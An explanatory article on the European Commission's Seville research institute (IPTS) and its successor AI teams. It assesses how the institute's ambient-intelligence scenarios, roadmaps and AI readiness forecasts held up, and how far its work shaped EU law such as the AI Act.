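# The EU's Seville research institute and its AI work: forecasts, influence on law and criticism

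## What the Seville institute was and what its AI teams do now

The Institute for Prospective Technological Studies (IPTS) was a research institute of the European Commission, the European Union's executive branch, in Seville, Spain. From 1994 to 2016 its staff studied how new technologies might change Europe's economy and society, mainly for the Commission's own departments. The IPTS belonged to the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, which advises on policy but cannot make or enforce law. The JRC no longer uses the institute's name but still has a site in Seville. Since 2018 teams there have studied artificial intelligence and helped other parts of the Commission apply EU digital law.

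The JRC is much older than its Seville branch. According to the Joint Research Centre's *60 stories for the 60th anniversary*, it began as a nuclear research organisation under the Euratom treaty of 1957, took up subjects such as the environment and solar power in the 1970s, and turned towards policy advice in the 1980s and 1990s. The Joint Research Centre (2024) put its staff at about 2,700. *JRC sites across Europe* lists six sites: Brussels (the headquarters), Geel in Belgium, Ispra in Italy, Karlsruhe in Germany, Petten in the Netherlands, and Seville.

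### Why the Commission wanted the institute, and why in Seville

The Institute for Prospective Technological Studies' *Annual Report 97* (1998) traces the institute to Jacques Delors, President of the Commission until January 1995, who wanted a centre inside the Commission for "prospective" (forward-looking) research on technology. Technology was playing a growing part in policy, and the centre would connect scientific experts with policymakers.

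That report's founding date of September 1994 is only partly right, because the institute already existed and moved to Seville that year. AEI's *Browse by EU Annual Reports*, a catalogue of EU documents at the University of Pittsburgh, lists IPTS annual reports from 1989 onwards. CORDIS, the Commission's research news service, recorded in *Institute for Prospective Technological Studies* that the move from Ispra took up much of the last quarter of 1994. The institute received a new mandate soon after.

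Seville won the institute largely because Spain offered to house it. CORDIS's *Commission selects Seville for the Institute for Prospective Technological Studies* reports that the Spanish government was increasingly interested in technology forecasting, wanted closer ties with the JRC, and was ready to supply premises and equipment. The two sides signed an agreement on 15 April 1994. Spain provided offices in the World Trade Center Expo building on the island of La Cartuja, according to La Moncloa's *Montero defends scientific backing for EU policies* (2025). The same government notice describes a new JRC building on the island, due to be fully occupied in 2027, on land the city has lent free for 75 years.

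### Customers, and what they did to the choice of subjects

Edith Cresson, the Commissioner for research, set out the mission of the Institute for Prospective Technological Studies (IPTS) in 1995. *IPTS Report 96* (1997) lists three parts of that mission: keeping a constant watch on new technology, researching the links between technology, employment and competitiveness, and working on request for other Commission departments or the European Parliament. It calls those departments and the Parliament the institute's principal "clientele". In 1997 the clients included the departments for industry, employment, agriculture, the environment, research, telecommunications, regional policy and energy, as well as two committees of the Parliament.

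The institute later put this relationship into its mission statement. Lorencic's directory entry *EC Joint Research Centre* (2013) records the mission as "customer-driven support to the EU policy-making process", with most of the work done at the request of the customers, other Commission departments. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1998)483* (1998) describes customer-driven research as an aim of the JRC as a whole. The JRC also earns part of its income from services to Commission departments and from outside contracts. That income came to about €73 million in the mid-2010s, on top of an annual budget of €374 million, according to *Foresight and Horizon Scanning*, a slide presentation by Scapolo, then deputy head of the JRC's foresight unit.

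In practice the institute's subjects followed the departments' portfolios. In 1997 it worked in twelve fields, including energy, transport, biotechnology and Mediterranean water management. Another was information and communication technology, which covered projects on electronic commerce, electronic money and governance. AI was not a separate field. In every field the institute used techno-economic analysis, which studies a technology through its markets, investment, productivity, jobs and competitiveness. A panel of economists led by the Nobel laureate Robert Solow vetted important documents.

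The clearest example of commissioned work came from a bureau that the institute set up with the Commission's environment department. Its staff studied the best available techniques for limiting pollution in particular industries, and local authorities relied on those studies when granting environmental permits. The studies had nothing to do with AI, but they show that technical work from Seville could acquire legal weight when a law provided for its use.

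The Institute for Prospective Technological Studies was not meant only to answer requests, however. According to its 1996 report, it also had to "understand and signal issues even before they are on the policy agenda", and the report for 1997 describes a policy of staying upstream of current negotiations. These aims were hard to reconcile with customer-driven work, because a department usually asks about a problem it already has. A subject that no department had yet taken up could enter the programme only through the technology watch. The institute seems to have leaned towards serving its customers. J. M. Cadiou, who became director in January 1998, said the main challenge ahead was to make the work more directly relevant to decision makers by tying it more closely to Europe's political agenda. The institute also proposed to measure its users' satisfaction by the growing number of requests,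 which measures demand but not whether the requests concerned the right things.

### How the institute studied the future

Foresight is the organised study of possible futures to inform present decisions. According to Scapolo's slides, it "does not predict the future". Scapolo says that forecasters often assume one probable future, whereas people doing foresight assume that many are possible and that today's choices help to bring one of them about. Foresight usually looks between five and thirty years ahead.

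*Scenarios* are the most familiar tool. A group of experts lists the forces that might change a field, picks out the most important and least certain, and combines these into a few consistent stories about, say, 2030. The group then asks what policies each story would require. For a JRC study of environmental industries, 41 experts took part in five workshops between April 2013 and March 2014. Another study, on food and health in 2050, produced four scenarios and a list of research priorities for the Commission's research department. Scapolo also counts the institute's work on ambient intelligence (computing built into everyday surroundings that recognises and responds to people) among the studies used to set research priorities.

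A *Delphi survey* gathers experts' views by questionnaire instead of in a meeting. In the first round, each expert answers alone, for example by giving the year in which a certain technology will be in common use. The organisers send back a summary of the answers, typically the median and the spread, and each expert may then revise their own. The answers tend to converge after two or more rounds. Because respondents do not argue face to face, a famous or forceful participant has less influence than in a meeting. However, experts who share a mistaken assumption can still converge on a wrong date.

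*Technology roadmaps* start from a goal and set out which components it requires, in what order and by when, and what research each one needs. Scapolo classes roadmapping as a tool for recommending action. A roadmap is therefore partly a plan, and a missed date may mean that nobody funded the work rather than that the roadmap's makers misjudged the technology.

The institute also relied on expert networks, since its small staff in Seville could not follow every laboratory. The largest was the European Science and Technology Observatory (ESTO), which began full operation in 1997 with fourteen organisations from eleven countries, including TNO in the Netherlands, VTT in Finland and the Science Policy Research Unit in Britain. Members were to alert the institute to breakthroughs and trends that might call for action at European level. In its first year ESTO completed twelve projects, one of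 them on internet commerce, and supplied 23 articles for the institute's monthly journal. The network helped the institute follow more research, but its members were specialists in technology policy and assessment, so the information it received was filtered by people with similar training and interests.

Anyone can later check the dates a Delphi survey produces, but a scenario is a story that may resemble the real outcome in some respects and not in others.

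### From the IPTS to AI Watch and HUMAINT

In 2016 the Joint Research Centre (JRC) adopted a new long-term strategy and reorganised. The *JRC Annual Report 2016* describes a shift towards "knowledge centres" for policy areas and "competence centres" for methods. Directorates replaced the old institutes, and the name IPTS disappeared. The mission stayed almost word for word the same. On the JRC's *Project team* page, the Fair and Sustainable Economy directorate dates its work from 1994 and still offers "customer-driven support", mainly at the request of other departments.

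The AI work began two years later, in December 2018, when the Commission published its first Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence. The plan provided for AI Watch, a service to monitor the development, uptake and impact of AI in Europe, which the JRC ran jointly with DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. According to the JRC's timeline, a working definition of AI followed in 2020, with a taxonomy and keywords for identifying AI research. The timeline also lists a method for rating the maturity of AI technologies, an index of indicators in 2021, and estimates of AI investment in the EU. This was the kind of techno-economic analysis the IPTS had done for decades, applied to AI.

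HUMAINT, short for "human behaviour and machine intelligence", started in 2018 as a project of the JRC's Centre for Advanced Studies, which brings in outside researchers. It first studied how machine intelligence affects human thinking, emotion and decisions. The team now studies recommender systems, face processing, conversational systems and automated driving, according to the JRC's *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)*. It assesses risks to safety, fundamental rights and mental well-being, develops methods for checking fairness, transparency and human oversight, and gives scientific advice on EU AI policy. No reliable staff figure exists for either HUMAINT or AI Watch.

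### ECAT and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's 2022 regulation on online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Operators of services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks those services pose to society, act to reduce them, and submit to independent audits. The Commission supervises these companies itself, so it needs people who can examine recommendation algorithms.

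The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) opened in Seville in April 2023. Its staff inspect and test platforms' algorithms, advise on access to data and carry out longer-term research, according to the centre's *About ECAT*. The centre is part of the JRC and works with DG CONNECT, which can send it requests. A recent vacancy notice, reproduced in EU Bubble Jobs' *Joint Research Centre is hiring a Scientific Project Officer*, lists producing evidence for formal infringement cases among the duties. This work is closer to enforcement than anything the IPTS did on technology, though the Commission still makes the decisions.

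FedScoop's *Europe's fight for AI transparency faces staff and pacing challenges* reported that ECAT had 35 full-time staff in late 2024, a small fraction of the hundreds of people at the Seville site. Before ECAT opened, Innovation Origins had reported a plan for 30 experts, so the centre reached roughly its intended size. FedScoop also described how hard it was to compete with private-sector salaries when recruiting.

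HUMAINT and ECAT overlap. The Joint Research Centre's *Open vacancy for researcher in trustworthy AI* (2026) places the research on human behaviour and machine intelligence inside the JRC's algorithmic transparency unit in Seville. The advertised post covers recommender systems, the protection of minors, and the evaluation of generative and general-purpose AI.

### The AI Act and the studies of general-purpose AI

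The AI Act is the EU's regulation on AI, which sets duties according to risk. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, began to apply a year later. Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which in this law means large-scale harm from the most capable or most widely used models. (The DSA uses the same term for the dangers of big platforms, such as the spread of illegal content.) The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the Act.

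From September 2024 to June 2025 the JRC, in close collaboration with the AI Office, coordinated an international pool of experts to work out how to tell which models fall under these rules. The Joint Research Centre's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025) presents the six resulting studies. They cover thresholds for the computing power used in training, ways to decide whether a model is general-purpose, when a modified model counts as a new one, how to identify high-impact capabilities, what safety benchmarks can show about systemic risk, and how much a model's reach among users should count.

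These reports are by outside experts and are not the JRC's own findings. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), for example, has one external author and three JRC editors, and carries a notice that its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. The JRC chose the questions and organised the answers. Its researchers also publish in their own names, and the JRC's *Transparency & oversight* page lists a critical review of AI benchmarks and an article in *Science*, written with the AI Office, on keeping risk evaluations proportionate.

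### What Seville should not get credit or blame for

A good deal of JRC work on AI and on the future happens outside Seville. In June 2014, while the institute still existed, the JRC moved its foresight work to a separate new unit attached to its central management. The successor team is led from Brussels, so JRC foresight reports of the past decade generally don't come from Seville. *Open position at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre* (Minghini, 2026) describes another unit, in Ispra, that develops AI-based tools for sharing data. Even ECAT has staff in Ispra and Brussels as well as Seville.

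AI Watch began as a monitoring service with a defined task, but by November 2025 the JRC was using the name for a web hub that gathers its AI research in general. A recent publication with the AI Watch label may therefore have no authors in Seville.

### What would count as success

An advisory body cannot take credit for a law or a fine as a regulator can, so its record has to be judged in other ways, such as by the accuracy of its forecasts. Dates that the institute or its experts gave are easy to compare with events. Scenarios are harder to judge, because their makers can fairly reply that they never meant to predict. But the Commission used such studies to decide which research to fund, which made sense only if the futures described were plausible. It is therefore reasonable to ask how much of them came about, and to give little credit for statements so vague that almost any outcome would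 fit.

Officials can ignore an accurate study or cite a poor one, so a study's influence on decisions has to be judged separately from its accuracy. The JRC says it played an "instrumental role" in informing the AI Act's terminology and risk classes. Better evidence of influence would be a definition or method taken from a JRC report into a legal text, or an enforcement decision based on ECAT's tests.

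Whether the institute studied the right problems is the hardest thing to judge. Customers do not commission studies of dangers they have not thought of, so a customer-driven institute could produce many accurate studies and still neglect the developments that turned out to matter most. The departments that chose the questions would be partly responsible for such a gap.

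## Which forecasts held up

The Seville institute rarely published plain forecasts, but four of its exercises on computing included dated expectations: a set of scenarios from 2001, a technology roadmap from 2003, a survey of about 200 information technologies that ended in 2005, and a 2020 report on the maturity of AI. The staff and their outside experts foresaw mobile devices, networks and online services fairly well, but they were much worse at judging when and how machines would become intelligent.

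These cases are a selection from more than two decades of work, so counting the hits and misses among them would not give the institute's overall success rate. Several outsiders have looked back at the work on ambient intelligence, but none of their reviews rates the institute's forecasts as a whole.

### A day in 2010, as imagined in 2001

Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues worked with 35 experts from across Europe on the four stories about ordinary people in *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (2001), which were meant to help set the agenda for EU research. Maria, a business traveller, carries a single computer on her wrist. Dimitrios has a "Digital Me" that answers his calls. Carmen shares a car to work and orders her shopping on the way. Annette and Solomon study in a learning centre that plans their day with them.

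The preface presents the stories as futures that "can (but need not) be realised", so a story is not wrong merely because 2010 turned out differently. Each story also combines many events, and ten independent events that each have an 80 per cent chance of happening will all happen only about 11 per cent of the time. The stories give no probabilities, so nobody can test whether the experts were overconfident.

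But Ducatel and colleagues did choose a year, and they proposed dates by which the technologies would have to reach the market. The table checks ten elements one by one to show what the experts thought plausible within ten years, and whether they could tell the easy parts from the hard ones. The present state of most elements is taken from *How close are we to a vision for 2010?* (Eden, 2026), a blogger's line-by-line review on the report's 25th anniversary.

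| Element of the stories | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One personal device replaces phone, laptop and organiser | By 2010, mostly | Smartphones did much of this from 2007, in the pocket and not on the wrist |
| Car unlocks as the driver approaches and starts at a button | By 2010 | Some luxury cars already did this in 2001 |
| Drivers pay automatically on entering the city centre | By 2010 | Singapore had such a system from 1998, Stockholm from 2007 |
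| Shopping waits in a locker after the shop has closed | By 2010 in places | Germany had parcel lockers in the early 2000s; Amazon's came in 2011 |
| Software translates a video call as people speak | Later | Ordinary users got this in the mid-2010s |
| Software speaks in its owner's voice | Later | Good copies arrived around 2020, but few people let one take their calls |
| Personal agent negotiates and buys for its owner | Later, in part | AI agents now carry out long tasks, but rarely bargain with one another |
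| Traveller walks through immigration without stopping | Absent, apart from trials | Passport chips speed up checks, but most travellers still stop at a reader |
| Public screen phones make mobiles unnecessary | Absent | People kept their own phones |
| City slows every car down when pollution rises | Absent | Some roads have variable speed limits, but drivers keep control |

Four of the ten existed by 2010, three came later and three have not arrived. The experts deserve only modest credit for the early successes, since keyless cars and automatic tolls were already in use somewhere when they met. Their business forecasts were more impressive. Before Facebook and YouTube existed, Ducatel and colleagues expected free services paid for by advertising, and large communities of users who would supply information at almost no cost.

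In February 2026 Eden wrote "Not even close" beside the passage in which Maria's agent strikes a deal with those of the hotel and the car-rental firm. By late 2026 that is too harsh a judgement of the technology, because AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But Maria's deal also needs hotels and car-rental firms whose systems will bargain with a stranger's software, and a traveller willing to be bound by the result, and neither is common. The Digital Me is even further away, because Dimitrios trusts it to put off his wife for him.

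The experts expected Carmen's story to come true later than Maria's and Dimitrios's, because her day required new infrastructure and changes in public behaviour. But much of Carmen's day came true first. Companies built the lockers and ride-hailing services, and cities introduced the tolls, while software that can imitate Dimitrios took until about 2020. The experts saw his story mainly as a matter of whether people would reveal their personality online, and they seem to have underestimated how hard it is to make a machine that can hold a conversation.

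Ducatel and colleagues name three "break points" that would shape ambient intelligence, including an advance in software that can hold a dialogue or negotiate towards a goal. They expected this advance to come from the gradual spread of techniques such as "fuzzy matching" rather than from one massively important breakthrough, and they thought Europe was well placed. Machine dialogue improved most after researchers began training very large neural networks on text, and American companies led this work.

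### The roadmap and its machines of 2015

The institute next tried to set a timeline for the vision. Da Costa and Punie, in *Ambient Intelligence in Everyday Life*, describe the method they used with the institute's network of outside research organisations. They divided everyday life into areas such as health, housing and shopping, and looked in each for functions where ambient intelligence might "make a difference", such as a museum visit that adapts to the visitor. They then listed the technologies each function needed, from displays to power sources, and placed both on a year-by-year timeline covering the next 15 to 20 years. The dates came from earlier studies and brainstorming, not from calculations based on measured trends.

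According to Florez-Revuelta and Chaaraoui, in *Technologies and Applications for Active and Assisted Living. What's next?*, the roadmap's makers expected several dozen technologies to be in wide use by 2015. Mobile networks faster than 3G, satellite navigation, screens of more than 50 inches and secure online payment were in wide use by then, but holographic displays, artificial noses and PCs that run for more than a year on a small battery were not.

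Two of the roadmap's forecasts for 2015 concern AI directly. It expected machines to write most software and computers to surpass human abilities in logic and learning. The software forecast was about a decade early. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, though probably not yet at most other employers. The logic forecast was roughly eleven years early, since it has become defensible only recently, as AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The learning forecast is harder to judge, because today's models know far more than any person but need far more text to learn it.

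The roadmap's date for humanlike creativity in computers was much closer than its date for logic. A summary by two of the roadmap's makers, in the European Commission's *The European Foresight Monitoring Network* (2008), reproduces the chart for culture. The chart runs from 2003 to beyond 2020 and places "Computers have humanlike creativity" towards the far end, well after the date for logic. Programs that paint pictures and write passable stories on request reached the general public in 2022. The experts probably assumed that reasoning would come first because computers were already good at calculation. The same chart forecast that tourism in some areas would be limited to visits over the internet, which has not happened.

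The charts used colours to show how uncertain each development was, and Florez-Revuelta and Chaaraoui note that their makers had played down the authority of both the scenarios and the roadmap. Some of the content was the view of a small group, and some was wishful thinking or science fiction. These caveats are a fair defence against the charge of bad forecasting, but they also make the dates less useful to an official deciding what to fund.

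### FISTERA and the technologies that were supposed to drive the rest

The third exercise, FISTERA, was much larger. It began in September 2002 and ran for three years. *Foresight on Information Society Technologies in the European Research Area (FISTERA)* (Compañó, Pascu and colleagues, 2006) reports that the institute and its partners assessed more than 200 technologies and held 21 workshops and meetings. Nearly 600 people took part in a Delphi survey in 2005. The survey's main published results rank the uses of technology by importance, with education first, followed by health and government. Little in the survey can be scored as right or wrong, because a ranking of this kind doesn't predict an outcome.

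For the database of technologies, experts linked each technology to the functions it made possible, the functions to services, and the services to places such as the home or the car. They rated the strength of each of some 2,500 links for 2004, 2010 and 2020. An algorithm then searched for technologies whose links multiplied and formed clusters over time, on the theory that progress in these would speed up progress elsewhere. It found seven "attractors": batteries, embedded systems (computers built into other objects), very small operating systems, bandwidth, storage, radio transmission, and software that handles the meaning of information.

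This list was a good guide to the next ten years, and most of it could describe what a smartphone needs. Several detailed forecasts were also sound. The project foresaw chips with more than a billion transistors by 2010, home appliances with a terabit of storage (about 125 gigabytes) from 2008, and connections of several megabits per second in most places by the end of the decade. It also expected individuals to overtake large media companies as makers of content and to compete for people's attention.

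Other predicted dates were wrong. The Commission's 2008 collection puts the "disappearance of the PC" in 2008–2010, but manufacturers still sell more than 200 million a year. Compañó and colleagues expected fuel cells to be standard in laptops by 2020. They also thought that privacy concerns might hold back technology for identifying people until 2010 but "should dissolve" in the following decade "as culture evolves". But in 2016 the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, one of the strictest privacy laws in the world.

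Machine learning is not among the seven attractors, but the project did follow AI, which it grouped with robots and "artificial life". It expected AI to reach the intelligence of a lizard by 2010 and of a mouse by 2020. These forecasts are almost impossible to score because AI has advanced too unevenly to be placed on a single scale of animal intelligence. Chess programs could beat any human player well before 2010, yet no robot in 2020 could find food and escape from cats as well as a mouse does.

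The reasons given for the forecast are easier to assess. Compañó and colleagues expected the gains to come from processing power, sensors, storage and "knowledge coding", or writing down what people know in a form machines can use. The decisive advances of the following decade came instead from systems that learn from examples, especially after 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins. An algorithm that works on links supplied by experts can only find connections that an expert has thought of. Compañó and colleagues acknowledged part of this weakness, noting that the database's design would always influence the results to some extent.

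### Readiness levels for AI

AI Watch set itself a stricter standard than the scenario writers had. It says it studies the progress of AI because policymakers need "accurate forecasts and timelines" to act in time.

*AI Watch Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Martinez-Plumed, Gomez Gutierrez and Hernandez-Orallo, 2020) starts from a scale that NASA developed for its own technology. The scale's nine technology readiness levels (TRLs) run from basic principles observed (1) to a system proven in use (9). The Joint Research Centre says it chose the scale because many so-called breakthroughs in AI are only highly cited papers or good scores on particular benchmarks. Neither shows that a system is ready for use outside the laboratory.

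An AI technology rarely has a single readiness level. Cars that keep their lane on a motorway are a mature product, for example, but cars that can drive anywhere in any weather are not. Martinez-Plumed and colleagues plotted readiness against generality, the range of situations a system has to cope with. Narrow technologies reached high readiness levels on these charts, while more general capabilities did not yet reach even the low ones. They compared charts for different times to forecast how some of the technologies would develop in the short and medium term.

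Driving still fits this picture in 2026. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but only in areas their operators have prepared, and nobody sells a car that can drive itself everywhere. Translation and virtual assistants fit it less well. In 2020 they were mostly separate products built for single tasks. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a single general model has been able to translate, answer questions and write computer programs. General language ability went from the bottom of the scale to mass use in little more than two years.

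The 2020 charts were a reasonable description of AI at the time, and they do not show that their makers ruled out one system taking over the work of several. But a method that extends each technology's trend separately was probably poorly suited to predicting that change. In the second edition, published in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, Martinez-Plumed and eight co-authors warned that people usually underestimate what AI can already do.

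The central idea has held up better than the forecasts. *RAIL* (2026), a proposal for automatically rating the maturity of AI projects, uses the nine-level version as one of its three foundations. It credits Martinez-Plumed and colleagues with showing that a readiness level means little without specifying how general the technology has to be.

### Why the misses happened

One explanation for the failures of ambient intelligence is that its promoters had a commercial interest in it. *The AMI innovation narrative*, by Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon, traces the idea to a June 1998 presentation at Philips, which was looking for a new direction for consumer electronics. The vision soon spread to the Commission's advisers. Martin Schuurmans, who chaired the advisers' working group on the 2001 scenarios, also headed Philips's Centre for Industrial Technology. Philips stood to sell more devices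 if the scenarios came true, though that does not make them dishonest.

Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon conclude that the promise of intelligence "largely failed", and that what people want remained elusive. Philips had tried to find out, opening a laboratory furnished as a home in 2002. Its researchers learned from interviews that people wanted the home of the future to be like the home of today. Another laboratory had a shop window that tracked a passer-by's gaze and displayed the shoes they were looking at. Some people disliked having their gaze displayed so large, and when two people looked in together, the system could not determine which person's gaze to track.

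Researchers in the field came to similar conclusions. *Ambient Intelligence 2.0*, which reviewed ten years of research, found that the original ideas about how the concept should develop "no longer hold" and that people preferred a more balanced life to one of maximum productivity. Markopoulos (2016) was more positive, arguing that much of the vision had already come true, though "true intelligence" remained elusive. These judgements are compatible, since sensors and networked devices did spread but few could interpret the behaviour of the people around them.

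The institute had heard much of this criticism early, from its own staff. Punie (2003), in *A social and technological view of Ambient Intelligence in Everyday Life*, warned that earlier market forecasts for smart homes had proved overoptimistic because suppliers rather than customers had driven the projects. The designers had paid little attention to housework, the most time-consuming work in the home. Punie also cited doubts that smart kitchen appliances would justify their cost. Two years earlier, the scenario writers had given Carmen a fridge that suggests recipes and orders the missing eggs. Such fridges exist, but most people who shop online use their phones. Punie also criticised scenarios in general for showing ideal users in a perfect world where little breaks down.

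These warnings had little visible effect on the roadmap, although Punie worked on that too. Da Costa and Punie pointed out that access to a technology does not guarantee its use. Early mobile internet services had failed in Europe, while text messaging had surprised the experts by succeeding. But they found such knowledge hard to fit into a chart, because the method suits things with clear and undisputed relations. The roadmap therefore kept its dates, with most of the doubts about demand left to the accompanying papers.

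Weak demand is only part of the explanation. Eden blames a lack of open standards for much of what is still missing, a danger the experts of 2001 had foreseen. They thought devices would need common platforms by about 2003 or 2004, either open or negotiated between companies. Apple and Google supplied the platforms for phones in 2007 and 2008, but devices from different makers still often work badly together.

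A lack of demand cannot explain the errors about AI either, since people took up capable chatbots very quickly once they existed. The experts wrongly assumed that intelligence would grow out of cheaper chips, more sensors and better-organised knowledge, and that people would encounter it in walls, clothes and kitchen appliances. Most people now use it through a phone or laptop connected to a distant data centre.

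## How far the work shaped EU law

Officials have drawn on Seville's work at several points in making and enforcing EU law, but no known public document shows that any law or enforcement decision would clearly have been different without it. The clearest signs of its influence are in research funding and in guidance on how to apply the AI Act. There is little evidence that the work influenced the text of the Act itself.

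Evidence of influence comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest:

1. **The institution's own claim.** The JRC has an interest in appearing useful, but its staff also know about meetings and drafts that outsiders never see.
2. **A citation in an official document.** This shows that the officials who wrote the document knew of the work, but not that it changed their minds.
3. **Matching text.** A definition, number or method appears in Seville's work and later in a law. The match counts for more if nobody else had proposed the same thing.
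4. **A decision that would probably have differed.** Officials planned one rule, for example, then received a study and adopted another.

Scientists inside the Commission give much of their advice in meetings and unpublished notes, so a lack of public records showing a study's influence is only weak evidence that it had none.

### Research money and biometric passports

The IPTS probably had its largest effect on spending. *Ambient Intelligence*, a 2004 presentation by Punie and Burgelman of the institute, described ambient intelligence as being at the core of the EU's information-technology research for 2003–2006. *Key Findings and Recommendations from the Evaluation Report* puts the budget for that research at €4 billion. However, many of the projects would have needed funding whatever the research was called.

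The Commission's advisory group on information technology had the idea before the institute worked on it, which limits how much credit the institute can take. According to Punie and Burgelman, the group issued its vision statement in 1999. The scenarios for 2010, which the group and the institute wrote together, followed in 2001, and the group's priorities for the new research programme came in 2002. The scenarios added characters, a date and a list of required technologies, which probably made the idea easier to turn into a research programme. But the money might well have gone in much the same direction without them.

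A study of biometrics (identifying people by their faces, fingerprints, irises or DNA) is a better test of influence on law, because legislators asked for it. The European Parliament's civil liberties committee requested the study in June 2004, according to the Institute for Prospective Technological Studies' *Biometrics at the Frontiers* (2005). The EU was then deciding whether to put biometric data in passports.

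The study came too late to influence that decision. Statewatch's *EU report on biometrics dodges the real issues* records that the Parliament rejected biometric passports in April 2004 and accepted them on 2 December, months before the study appeared. The committee heard experts in October. EDRi's *Biometrics experts sceptical about quick introduction* (2004) reports that Carlos Coelho, the member in charge of the passport file, had some doubts about adding biometric identifiers to travel documents. But the Parliament had little power over the outcome. Hornung's *The European Regulation on Biometric Passports* describes a procedure with no public debate, in which the Council, made up of national governments, overruled the Parliament.

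The Institute for Prospective Technological Studies treated government use of biometrics as "both inevitable and necessary" and examined the consequences. Its staff expected that people who had grown used to biometrics at borders would also accept them in shops and offices, and called this the "diffusion effect". They recommended a clearly defined purpose for each system and fallback procedures for people whom a machine wrongly rejects or whose fingerprints it cannot read. Tony Bunyan, the editor of Statewatch, a civil liberties group, described the institute's work as "a poor report which puts economics and profit above liberties and privacy".

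One later change in the law resembles the study's advice. In 2009 the EU exempted children under twelve, and people who physically cannot give fingerprints, from the fingerprint requirement for passports. The match is too general to be strong evidence that the study influenced the law, since any official who had run a trial would have met people with unreadable fingerprints. No known document connects the exemption with the study.

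### Who defined AI for the AI Act

The most important term in the AI Act is "AI system", because the Act's rules on AI systems do not apply to software outside the definition. The Joint Research Centre says it played an "instrumental role" in the Act's terminology, and this definition is the first place to check that claim.

The Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020) came out fourteen months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The researchers started from a definition by the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of 52 outside specialists. They then analysed 55 documents from policy, research and industry, and used software to extract common terms from a large body of AI literature. AI Watch needed the resulting taxonomy and keywords to find AI companies and papers in databases, not to decide who has to obey a law.

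| Text | How it defines AI | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | A machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans | A shared definition for governments |
| AI Watch, February 2020 | The expert group's definition, plus fields such as reasoning, planning, learning and perception, each with keywords | Monitoring companies and research |
| Proposed AI Act, April 2021 | Software that uses a listed technique to produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans | Law |
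| Final AI Act, Article 3(1), 2024 | A machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to produce such outputs | Law |

The Commission took the core of its proposed definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Both texts contain the phrase "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The part of the proposal most likely to reflect the Seville institute's work is its list of techniques, which covered machine learning, methods based on logic and knowledge, and statistics, search and optimisation. AI Watch's taxonomy includes most of these subjects, but so do AI textbooks, and the proposal arranged them differently. Legislators dropped the list from the final Act and moved the definition still closer to the OECD's wording. They also wrote in the preamble that the definition should be closely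 aligned with the work of international organisations.

The Commission cited the JRC's work on defining AI but chose the OECD's definition. Before proposing a major law, the Commission publishes an assessment of the problem and the available options. Its *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the AI Act describes the definition of AI as "highly contested" and cites the JRC's 2020 report and its forthcoming update in a footnote. The next sentence introduces the OECD's definition, and the JRC's does not appear in the discussion. So Commission officials knew the Seville work and used it as a survey of the field.

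The proposed Act later influenced the Joint Research Centre's own work. *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, from October 2021, includes the Act's legal definition in its review but keeps a separate working definition, because the legal one was not precise enough for the Centre's monitoring.

### The risk classes

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses and leaves most others almost unregulated. The evidence that the JRC shaped this scheme is no better. The European Commission had already proposed special rules for high-risk uses in a white paper of February 2020, and a German government commission had recommended five levels of risk in October 2019. In a footnote about the dangers to human rights, the European Commission's assessment relies mainly on SIENNA, an EU-funded research project, and lists a 2018 JRC report on AI under "see also".

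The clearest published link between Seville's research and the risk classes dates from after the proposal. The Joint Research Centre lists an article, to which its researchers contributed, that applied the Act's risk levels to existing uses of facial processing. Such work can help people interpret the classes, but it came too late to have helped create them.

The Commission's digital department also hired consultants, among them Devenyi, Georgiev and de Pierrefeu (2021), who produced the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. The department's contact person was Martin Ulbrich, apparently the same Martin Ulbrich who had co-written the institute's biometrics study in Seville sixteen years earlier. If so, some of the institute's experience may have reached the Act through a former member of staff, which citations would not show.

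The Joint Research Centre says its teams advised "throughout the process that led to the AI Act", including on definitions and cybersecurity. That is plausible for an in-house service. But calling the work "instrumental" suggests that the Act's terms or classes would have been different without it, and the public evidence shows only that the work was cited.

### Standards and a liability law that failed

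The institute's work is more likely to gain legal weight through technical standards, which influence how companies comply with the AI Act. The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy, human oversight and good data, which European standards bodies are meant to turn into detailed specifications. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published its reference, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

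In 2023 the Joint Research Centre (JRC) published an analysis of the standards bodies' preliminary work plan. This let the Commission compare the planned standards with the Act's requirements while there was still time to ask for changes. The analysis was useful, but evidence of influence would require a draft standard that changed in response, and no such change is known. JRC teams also wrote about how to document high-risk systems, and explained in another article that the Act does not require "explainable AI" (methods for showing why a system gave a particular answer), although such methods can help people oversee a system.

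The proposed AI Liability Directive dealt with lawsuits over harm caused by AI systems. A person who has been harmed may be unable to prove the cause, because only the company understands how its system works. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had led to the system's harmful output. The Joint Research Centre contributed a paper that used practical cases to analyse this burden of proof.

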